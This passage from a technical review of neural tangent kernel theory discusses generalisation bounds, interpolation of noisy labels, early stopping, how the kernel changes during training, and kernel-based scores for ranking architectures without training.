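| 100 | 1.44 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With noisy labels, the bound never falls below the error of the trivial predictor, while the network's test error comes close to 0.5, the lowest that any method can reach. Without noise, the bound does better but still falls too slowly. At n/d = 100, its main term is 0.28, while the actual error is 0.01.

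Fitting the labels less closely would not reduce the test error in this example. The best ridge penalty for the linear problem is s² = 0.25, and the network already behaves as if the penalty were 1, so increasing it would move the network further from the best value. With 10,000 examples in 784 dimensions, the network's squared error is 0.024, compared with 0.021 at the best penalty.

When n is between d^k and d^(k+1), the network learns only the part of the target that a polynomial of degree k can express. Montanari and Zhong tried a target with components of degree 1, 2 and 4 in 20 dimensions, and the test error was still well above zero at n ≈ d². Their result is for the linearised model, and to transfer it to an actual network with a smooth activation and ordinary output scaling, they need md to be much larger than both n² and n⁵/d⁴.

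### Interpolating noise in few dimensions

When d instead stays fixed as n grows, the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel's integral operator decay like i^(−(d+1)/d) and never level off. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates* for deep ReLU networks with biases, under mild conditions on the input distribution. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere and labels with any noise, they also show that the error of the fully trained network falls more slowly than n^(−c) for every c > 0. They note that this is consistent with reports of harmless interpolation because d grows with n in those results.

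Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on R* that, for n equally spaced one-dimensional inputs, a wide two-layer network trained for long enough comes within about √(log n)/n² of the straight lines joining neighbouring data points. If the labels have independent noise of variance s², the squared error therefore stays above a positive constant however large n is. The noise contributes ⅔s² on average, because a point at a fraction t of the way between two inputs receives noise of variance s²((1 − t)² + t²).

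The smallest eigenvalue determines how long this takes. Lai and colleagues show that λ_min is proportional to the smallest gap between inputs, here 1/(n − 1). When the loss is averaged over the examples, the slowest component decays at a rate of order 1/n², and their result requires a training time of order n² log n. The best stopping time is of order n^(2/3). For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, these times are about 900 million and 460.

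Lai and colleagues suspect that in many reported cases of harmless overfitting, training stopped before the loss was close to zero. Experimenters often stop training a classifier when it labels every training example correctly, which can happen long before the loss approaches zero. In their experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR10, classifiers reached perfect training accuracy close to the best stopping time when the labels were clean, and increasingly long after it as the researchers corrupted more labels.

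Ju, Lin and Shroff (2021) study finite-width linearised ReLU networks without biases in *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models*. For targets that the infinite-width kernel can represent, their bound on the error falls as neurons are added and approaches a limit that depends on n and the noise. In many simpler linear models, by contrast, the error eventually rises back to that of predicting zero. Ju and colleagues also prove that for cubes and higher odd powers, which such a network cannot represent, the infinitely wide model's error stays above a fixed positive level however much data it is trained on.

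Their upper bound allows the noise to be amplified by a factor that grows roughly like n^(d−½), because it uses only a lower bound on λ_min. In the simulations on a circle with 20,000 neurons, however, the extra error due to noise barely changed as n increased.

One formula covers both the harmless and the harmful cases. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan published it in 2021, using methods from statistical physics. Let ℓᵢ be the eigenvalues of the integral operator and cᵢ the target's coefficients on its eigenfunctions. For an interpolating model, choose τ so that the shares fᵢ = ℓᵢ/(ℓᵢ + τ) add up to n, and let A = (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ². The squared error against the true target is then approximately

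[ Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ)² cᵢ² + s²A ] / (1 − A).

Each fᵢ is the share of an eigenfunction that the model learns. In high dimensions, only about d eigenfunctions have a share close to 1. The rest of the total comes from the tiny shares of a very large number of other eigenfunctions, and the squares of these shares add almost nothing to A. Inserting the eigenvalues of H∞ reproduces the error formula of Montanari and Zhong.

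If the eigenvalues decay like i^(−q), too few eigenfunctions have similar eigenvalues to spread the fit so thinly. A tends to 1 − 1/q, and the noise contributes (q − 1)s². With the decay rate of Li and colleagues, this contribution is s²/d, which is a tenth of the noise variance in 10 dimensions and a hundredth in 100. The formula approximates the eigenfunctions as random Gaussian features. This approximation is poor in one dimension, where it gives s² instead of ⅔s².

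A model with a small average test error can also have large errors close to the test inputs. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, allow an adversary to move each test input by up to a fixed distance. In fixed dimension, the worst-case error of the interpolating kernel model then diverges as n grows. They prove a similar failure for a model that uses a kernel with added spikes, even though its ordinary test error does go to zero, because an adversary can always reach a spike as the inputs become denser.

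### When interpolation beats early stopping

*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) tracks the error throughout training for a classification problem. A fraction p of the labels are coin flips, and the rest are the sign of a linear function of the input. The inputs lie on a sphere, n/d stays fixed as both grow, and the kernel is a fixed function h of the cosine between two inputs. As before, the kernel matrix reduces to a linear part of strength h′(0) plus h(1) − h(0) − h′(0) times the identity, where the identity term comes from the nonlinear part of the kernel.

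Only the ratio b of the second strength to the first matters. Starting from any fixed initial scale, stopping early lowers the test error exactly when

b < π/(2(1 − p)²) − 1.

Otherwise the error keeps falling until the model has fitted every label, including random ones. The number of examples per dimension does not affect the threshold.

The reason is the built-in penalty. The right-hand side of the inequality is the best ridge strength for fitting a linear model to these labels. It grows with p because random labels are noise, and it is 0.57 even at p = 0 because a linear function can't match a sign exactly. If b is below this value, the interpolating model has too little regularisation, and stopping early adds some. If b is above it, the model has too much, and training to the end leaves as little of it as possible. If the two are equal, the interpolating model has the right amount, and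 Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that its error is then the lowest that any kernel in the family reaches at any training time.

For H∞, h(1) is ½, h(0) is 0 and h′(0) is ¼, so b = 1, and the inequality gives a threshold of p ≈ 0.114. When a smaller fraction of the labels is replaced by coin flips, the infinitely wide two-layer network does best by fitting every label, including the wrong ones. At the threshold, no other kernel in the family does better. The error on clean labels there is 9.0% with 10,000 examples in 784 dimensions, and 3.2% with 100 examples per dimension. In both cases, label noise alone keeps the main term of Arora and colleagues' bound at about 0.93 or more.

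Even on the other side of the threshold, interpolation may increase the test error only slightly. For a kernel with b ≈ 1.9, the contour lines on their map of the benefit of optimal early stopping range only from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. A well-chosen ridge penalty does slightly better than early stopping and matches the best kernel in the family.

The motivation came from experiments on trained networks. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used 5,600 CIFAR10 images of cats and dogs with true labels and 1,400 images of cars with random ones. Fixed-feature models and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the cars. Large, deep convolutional networks reached their best accuracy after fitting every car and barely declined afterwards. The result held with other losses, data augmentation and random labels on cats and dogs. Oymak and colleagues saw the opposite in a 20-layer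 ResNet trained with half the labels wrong, so the pattern may depend on the amount of noise and the training recipe. The kernel theory proves that such behaviour is possible but does not explain how a deep network would arrive at a favourable kernel.

### Why bounds based on the norm miss this

The worked example shows why the bound exceeds the actual test error. With 10,000 examples, 784 dimensions and s = 0.5, the quadratic form yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is about 12,200. Noise accounts for about 9,300 of this, nearly all of it from spikes that new inputs never fall on. But the norm doesn't distinguish these spikes from a linear function. A linear function of the same norm would have a typical size of about 2, twice that of the target, and could point in any direction. The Rademacher argument has to cover that function as well.

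Montanari and Zhong note that the bound is of order one throughout their setting. Two theoretical results suggest that a better proof of the same kind would still give a bound of order one.

In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a classification problem in which a linear classifier trained by gradient descent has a test error near zero. Each input contains a signal and a large amount of random noise. Reversing the noise in every training input gives an equally likely training set, and the trained classifier gets every example in it wrong. A uniform bound limits the gap between training and test error for a whole set of classifiers at once, so in this problem it has to be close to 1, even if it covers only the classifiers that gradient descent typically produces.

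Bartlett and Long reached a related conclusion in 2020 for linear regression with the smallest-norm interpolating solution. They considered bounds that depend only on the fitted function, the number of examples n and the confidence level, and that satisfy a mild condition on how they change with n. For some data distributions, every valid bound of this type stays above a positive constant while the true excess error goes to zero. The main term of Arora and colleagues' bound is of this type, since it depends only on n and the norm of the fitted function.

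The replies still use uniform bounds but apply them differently. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy compare the trained predictor with a surrogate, for example one fitted to the same data without the label noise. A uniform bound works well for the surrogate's class, and a separate argument limits the difference between the two predictors. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro keep the interpolating predictor but apply the bound only to functions that have small norm and zero training error. This excludes the linear function of size 2, which meets the norm condition but does not fit the labels. In their noisy linear regression problem, the restricted bound explains why the error goes to zero, which the ordinary bound cannot do.

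### Estimating the error instead of bounding it

Generalised cross-validation, which Craven and Wahba introduced in the 1970s, estimates the test error from the same eigenvalues and label projections as the bound. For kernel ridge regression with penalty μ², it takes the mean squared training error and divides it by

[ (1/n) Σᵢ μ²/(λᵢ + μ²) ]².

The expression in brackets is the average share of the labels that the model leaves unfitted. As the penalty goes to zero, the training error and the divisor both vanish, and their ratio tends to

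n Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ² / (Σᵢ 1/λᵢ)².

Small eigenvalues dominate both sums, so their effects largely cancel in the estimate, but not in the bound. If all the inputs are perpendicular and the labels are ±1, the main term of the bound is 2, while the estimate is 1, which is correct because the kernel model predicts zero at any new input.

In the example with 10,000 noisy labels, the estimate and the exact formula both give a mean squared error of 0.274 on noisy labels. The square root is 0.52, compared with 1.56 from the bound. The estimate is still close in one dimension, where the random-feature approximation is poor. For straight-line interpolation of equally spaced points whose labels are pure noise, it gives 1.5s², and the true value is 1.67s².

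Wei and colleagues tested the estimate on their ResNet kernels and image datasets. It accurately predicted the test error of kernel regression, while most theoretical analyses failed to capture even the qualitative behaviour. They also proved that the estimate converges to the true error whenever the kernel matrix satisfies a local random-matrix law, a condition on how closely the matrix follows its large-sample limit.

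The accuracy of generalised cross-validation depends on that condition. Arora and colleagues' theorem has a stated probability of failure for any distribution that satisfies its assumptions, whereas generalised cross-validation has no comparable guarantee at a fixed sample size. Without a penalty, the estimate also divides by the squares of the eigenvalues, so it is even more sensitive to rounding than the quadratic form. Adding a small penalty avoids this and, unlike jitter in the bound, does not invalidate the result, because the estimate then refers to the ridge predictor with that penalty.

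## Checking whether the trained network still follows its kernel

Arora and colleagues' bound assumes that the kernel matrix K hardly changes during training. The proofs guarantee this only for networks far wider than any used in practice. K might also hardly change in a narrower network, but this has to be checked.

### How to run the check

One check compares K(0), the kernel matrix at initialisation, with K(t), the matrix after t epochs (passes over the training data). *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2022) uses two measures. The relative kernel difference is ‖K(t) − K(0)‖/‖K(0)‖, and the kernel correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the entries of the two matrices. If training doubles every entry of K, the relative difference is 1 but the correlation stays at 1. The network learns twice as fast, while the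 eigenvectors and the general main term, (2/n)√(trace K × yᵀK⁻¹y), stay the same. A falling correlation is more serious because it means training has done more than rescale the kernel.

Even when the relative difference between the two matrices is small, λ_min can change greatly. If the largest eigenvalue of K is 5,000 and λ_min is 0.01, a change of two millionths of K's spectral norm can reduce λ_min to zero. The quadratic form therefore has to be computed for both matrices.

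One can also test the kernel approximation directly by training the linearised network on the same data and comparing its predictions on held-out examples with those of the real network.

A third is to measure label alignment before and after training. The usual quantity is yᵀKy, often divided by ‖y‖²‖K‖_F to remove the scale, which gives the kernel-target alignment. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, prefer alignment because the kernel norm depends on the smallest eigenvalues, which are hard to estimate. For a finite sample, their inequality between the two reads

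yᵀK⁻¹y ≥ ‖y‖⁴ / yᵀKy.

Low alignment therefore guarantees a large quadratic form, but the form can also be large when alignment is high. Suppose 10,000 labels of ±1 have 99% of their squared length on an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1,000 and 1% on one with eigenvalue 0.01. The inequality gives a lower bound of about 10 on the quadratic form, which corresponds to a main term of 0.045. The actual form is about 10,010, so the main term is 1.41.

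### What practical networks do

Mok and colleagues trained five architectures drawn at random from NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark of 15,625 image classifiers. On CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and a small version of ImageNet, the kernel's correlation with the initial kernel fell quickly in the first epochs and then levelled off. Its relative difference from the initial kernel rose and plateaued around the middle of training. Both changes were larger on the harder datasets. Mok and colleagues computed each kernel from a single image, so the measurements show that the gradients changed a lot, but not how the eigenvectors of the kernel over a training set changed.

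*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that predictions from the infinite-width limit did not hold for practical architectures in optimisation, uncertainty estimation and continual learning (training on a sequence of tasks). In a sequential decision problem, a method that relied on the kernel regime to decide when to explore did only slightly better than a random baseline.

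### Training at the edge of stability

In the linear recursion, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks only if ηλ is below 2. With a constant kernel, a learning rate that starts below this limit stays below it. In real networks, the kernel can change enough to break this guarantee. The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, and Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that it typically rises during training until it reaches 2/η, then oscillates around that value. This behaviour is called the edge of stability. For the squared loss, the sharpness is approximately a constant multiple of the largest eigenvalue of K, so a network whose sharpness has risen to 2/η has already left the kernel regime.

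*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* tracks the eigenvectors during this phase. The main experiment trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 CIFAR10 images from two classes, labelled ±1, using full-batch gradient descent. Runs with different learning rates started from the same weights and stopped at about the same training loss. Larger learning rates gave a higher final kernel-target alignment. The same held when the four-layer network was trained on random batches of 256 or 1,024 examples, and for a small vision transformer, two convolutional networks and BERT-small, a language model fine-tuned on 1,024 film reviews.

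Most of the increase came while the sharpness was falling. The table shows the average change in alignment per step.

| Network | Steps | While sharpness fell | While sharpness rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 72–120 | +0.0029 to +0.0065 | −0.0014 to +0.0003 |
| Vision transformer | 130–425 | +0.00023 to +0.00067 | about −0.00004 |
| VGG-11 (convolutional) | 12–48 | +0.0043 to +0.0336 | +0.0006 |

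A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. After a short initial phase its kernel matrix is approximately

K = c² XᵀX + vvᵀ,

where the columns of X are the inputs, c is the length of the second-layer weight vector, and v is a vector with one entry per example. By the time the sharpness starts to fall, v points almost exactly along the labels. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the predictions swing back and forth with growing size along the top eigenvector of XᵀX. Once the swings are large enough, they push c² down while ‖v‖² keeps growing. The label term therefore makes up more of K after each episode. The proof assumes a particular spectrum for the data and that the first layer has rank one.

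An intervention supports the same explanation for nonlinear networks. The researchers replaced gradient descent with a smooth flow in which a penalty on sharpness takes the place of the oscillations. Removing the penalty partway through training led to lower final alignment than keeping it.

The gain on new data was small where they measured it. After the same total amount of training (learning rate times steps), the test loss was 1.211 with a learning rate of 0.8 and 1.199 with 1.2. They also tracked a version of yᵀK⁻¹y during training, which fell faster when the sharpness was falling. For the four-layer network, they first added jitter of 0.0005 times the largest eigenvalue, which hides most of the effect of the smallest eigenvalues.

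### What the linearised network predicts

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained networks and their linearised versions on the same images with different labels, usually for 100 epochs of stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss. The networks ranged from small ones to an 18-layer ResNet.

The first experiment labelled CIFAR10 images with the signs of the entries of one eigenvector of the initial kernel matrix. Labels along eigenvector j have a quadratic form of about n/λⱼ (taking signs changes the vector, so this is not exact), so they should be harder to learn when the eigenvalue is smaller. This was true for both the linearised models and the real networks. With smaller eigenvalues, the ResNet also took more steps to reach a training loss of 0.01, and its weights moved further. But the linearised models predicted these labels much better than the networks did.

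The second experiment used linear targets, labelling each input x by the sign of v·x. A formula based on the network's derivatives with respect to both weights and inputs gives the kernel's alignment with each direction v. Convolutional networks were more accurate in the directions with higher alignment, as the formula predicts, but this time they clearly outperformed their linearised versions.

The third experiment used real labels, and the task was to distinguish the first five CIFAR10 classes from the other five. Some networks performed much better than their linearised versions, but mostly on larger training sets. With few examples, the weights stayed closer to their starting values and the networks performed similarly to their linearised versions.

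The kernel therefore ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty in the first two experiments, even where it predicted the wrong error. This is enough to compare two sets of labels on the same images, as Arora and colleagues did with random labels, but not to guarantee the network's error. The first experiment is a bigger problem for a bound, because an upper bound on the kernel model's error need not hold for a network that does worse.

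Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also measured how the kernel changes. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the share of 10,000 training labels captured by the kernel's top 50 eigenvectors grew substantially during training. Oymak and colleagues had found that a ResNet adapted to its labels in the same way.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained LeNet to predict the sign of the 500th eigenvector and compared the kernel's alignment with the first 1,000 eigenvectors before and after training. All the alignments grew because the gradients got longer, but the alignment with the 500th grew far more than any other. The rest kept roughly their original proportions. This concentrated growth resembles the vvᵀ term in the linear network.

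### Why the final kernel cannot replace the initial one

When K changes this much, an obvious idea is to put the final kernel into the bound. A short calculation shows why this fails. Suppose training adds a multiple of the label direction to the initial matrix, so that the final matrix is K + c yyᵀ/n with labels of ±1. If Q is the initial quadratic form, the final one is

1 / (1/Q + c/n),

which is at most n/c for any labels. With n = 10,000 and an initial trace of 5,000, choosing c = 5,000 doubles the trace and brings the quadratic form down to at most 2. The main term is then at most 0.028, even for random labels, on which every classifier is wrong half the time.

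The final kernel depends on the training labels, but the Rademacher argument needs a class of functions fixed in advance. A valid bound based on the final kernel would have to account for all the kernels that training could have produced.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained the ResNet on the sign of the 400th eigenvector, then trained two linear models on the same labels, one with the network's initial gradients and one with its final gradients. The model with the final gradients fitted the training labels much faster, but its test accuracy was much lower than the other model's and about the same as the network's. This drop in accuracy appeared after only a few epochs of training the network. On the real CIFAR10 labels, however, the change in gradients during training greatly improved test accuracy for some networks. Faster fitting and a smaller quadratic form under the final kernel can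 therefore accompany either better or worse test accuracy.

### Targets built by composing functions

Networks can far outperform their kernels when the target is a composition of simple functions. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, study inputs on a circle, where the kernel's eigenfunctions are sines and cosines. For a ReLU kernel with biases, the eigenvalue at frequency k falls like 1/k² at any depth, so the squared kernel norm of a wave with frequency k grows like k².

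Ganguli and Constantinescu's main example uses a tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it L times in a row gives a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) teeth. A network with L layers of two neurons represents this sawtooth exactly, but the sawtooth's squared kernel norm is of order 4^L. They conclude that kernel regression needs at least order 4^L examples, while the best possible method needs at most order L⁴, up to logarithms. For L = 12, these are about 17 million and 21,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

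4^L is too high. The proof uses a lower bound for the hardest function with a given norm, and the sawtooth need not be the hardest. Lai and colleagues proved that, for one-dimensional inputs, the interpolation is nearly straight-line. Such interpolation recovers a noise-free sawtooth once each tooth has several points, which takes order 2^L examples, up to logarithms. This is still exponential in L, so the main conclusion holds, but 2^L does not catch up with L⁴ until L = 16.

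Gradient descent also fails to learn the sawtooth. For L of about 5 or more, every network that Ganguli and Constantinescu trained ended with a test loss of about 1/12, the same as always predicting the average. To compare the kernel with a network that does learn, they used parities, where each input has d coordinates equal to ±1 and the label is the product of k of them. The network had two layers and 512 neurons. Always predicting zero gives a squared error of 1.

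| d | k | Examples | Kernel error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.07 | 0.0003 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 1.02 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.07 |

The kernel has the same eigenvalue for every product of k coordinates, so it cannot favour the relevant one. With 30 coordinates there are 4,060 products of three and 27,405 products of four. Only the second row has more examples than products, and the kernel clearly begins to learn only in that row. The network, by contrast, can adjust its neurons to the relevant coordinates.

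This advantage depends on the target. On smooth waves with few oscillations, the gap did not grow with frequency. With 5,000 examples, the kernel's error was about 10⁻¹¹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the network.

For a parity of four coordinates out of 30, with inputs scaled to length 1, the squared norm under H∞ is about one million. The main term of the bound therefore falls below 1 only with about two million examples, but the trained network needed 10,000 to make its error negligible. A tighter proof would not bring the requirement down to 10,000, because an infinitely wide network in the kernel regime would do hardly better than chance with that many examples. A bound computed at initialisation describes the infinitely wide network, which is a different predictor from the trained one.

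### Ranking architectures without training

Architecture search chooses a network design from thousands of candidates. Training them all takes a lot of computation, so several methods score each candidate from its kernel at initialisation. *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2021) uses the condition number λ_max/λ_min. The largest stable learning rate is about 2/λ_max, so the slowest component of the error shrinks at a rate proportional to λ_min/λ_max. A network with a large condition number should therefore be hard to train.

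On NAS-Bench-201, Kendall's rank correlation between the kernel's condition number and test accuracy was −0.42. This correlation is the share of pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so the design with the smaller condition number was more accurate in about 71% of pairs. The search method TE-NAS combines the condition number with the number of linear regions into which a ReLU network divides its input space, which had a correlation of 0.5 with test accuracy. The search took half an hour on one graphics processor for CIFAR10 and four hours for ImageNet. *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021) later reported a correlation of −0.59 for the condition number.

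Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization Properties of NAS under Activation and Skip Connection Search*, justify the use of λ_min with a bound on test error. Up to constants and logarithms, its main term is

√L (3ρ + 1)^(L−1) √( yᵀy / (λ_min n) ),

where L is the number of layers and ρ is the steepest slope of any activation function. As in other bounds based on λ_min alone, n cancels for labels of ±1. With three ReLU layers and no skip connections, the factor in front is about 28, and λ_min would have to exceed 768 for the main term to fall below 1. The diagonal entries of this kernel are 3, so λ_min is at most 3 and the bound is vacuous.

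Zhu and colleagues also state that λ_min grows like n/d once n is at least of order d⁴, which would make the bound improve with more data. This cannot be right for their unit-length inputs, because λ_min cannot exceed the kernel matrix's diagonal entries, which do not depend on n.

Their search method, Eigen-NAS, ranks the candidates by the sum of the diagonal entries of K and does not compute λ_min either. This sum contains almost no information about the smallest eigenvalue. *NASI* (2021), which also needs no training, uses an approximation to the same sum. Eigen-NAS then picks the best of its top 20 candidates by validation error. On NAS-Bench-201, the chosen networks reached 93.46% on CIFAR10 and 71.42% on CIFAR100, close to the 93.90% and 71.24% of TE-NAS. These accuracies are evidence for combining the diagonal sum with a validation step, but they do not test λ_min.

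Mok and colleagues tested the kernel scores more widely, on samples of 1,000 architectures from each benchmark. They reproduced the published correlation for the condition number on NAS-Bench-201 but found almost no correlation on the other benchmarks. The table gives Kendall correlations with final test accuracy, with the sign of the condition number reversed so that higher is better. The last column is for label alignment, measured after one epoch of training.

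| Benchmark | Condition number at initialisation | Frobenius norm of K at initialisation | Label alignment after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | 0.094 | −0.022 | 0.308 |
| NDS-DARTS | 0.145 | 0.234 | 0.408 |
| NDS-ENAS | 0.162 | 0.065 | 0.416 |
| NDS-NASNet | 0.146 | −0.073 | 0.357 |
| NDS-Amoeba | 0.013 | 0.157 | 0.396 |

A correlation of 0.162 means ranking 58% of pairs correctly, and 0.013 means about 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. No single way of handling batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals using batch statistics, worked well for all the initial scores. The scores also depended on the random initialisation. With plain Gaussian weights, the correlation for the Frobenius norm dropped almost to zero, while the correlation for the condition number fell less.

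NAS-Bench-201 may make these scores look better than they are, because some of its designs barely work and separating those from working designs is easier than ranking good ones. Mok and colleagues sampled a group of 200 low-accuracy architectures that averaged 11.55%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. When they compared only architectures from the same tenth of the accuracy ranking, the correlations in most groups varied widely from sample to sample.

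Their label alignment does better because it measures changes during training that the initial kernel does not capture. It rose sharply in the first epochs for the accurate architectures and stayed flat for the poor ones. Mok and colleagues sampled 100 designs at random, trained each for five epochs and kept the one with the highest alignment. The chosen designs reached 94.03% accuracy on CIFAR10 and 46.30% on the small ImageNet, compared with 93.90% and 42.38% for TE-NAS. The best designs in the benchmark reach 94.37% and 47.31%. The search took 5,400 seconds of processor time on CIFAR10, about two and a half times as long as TE-NAS.
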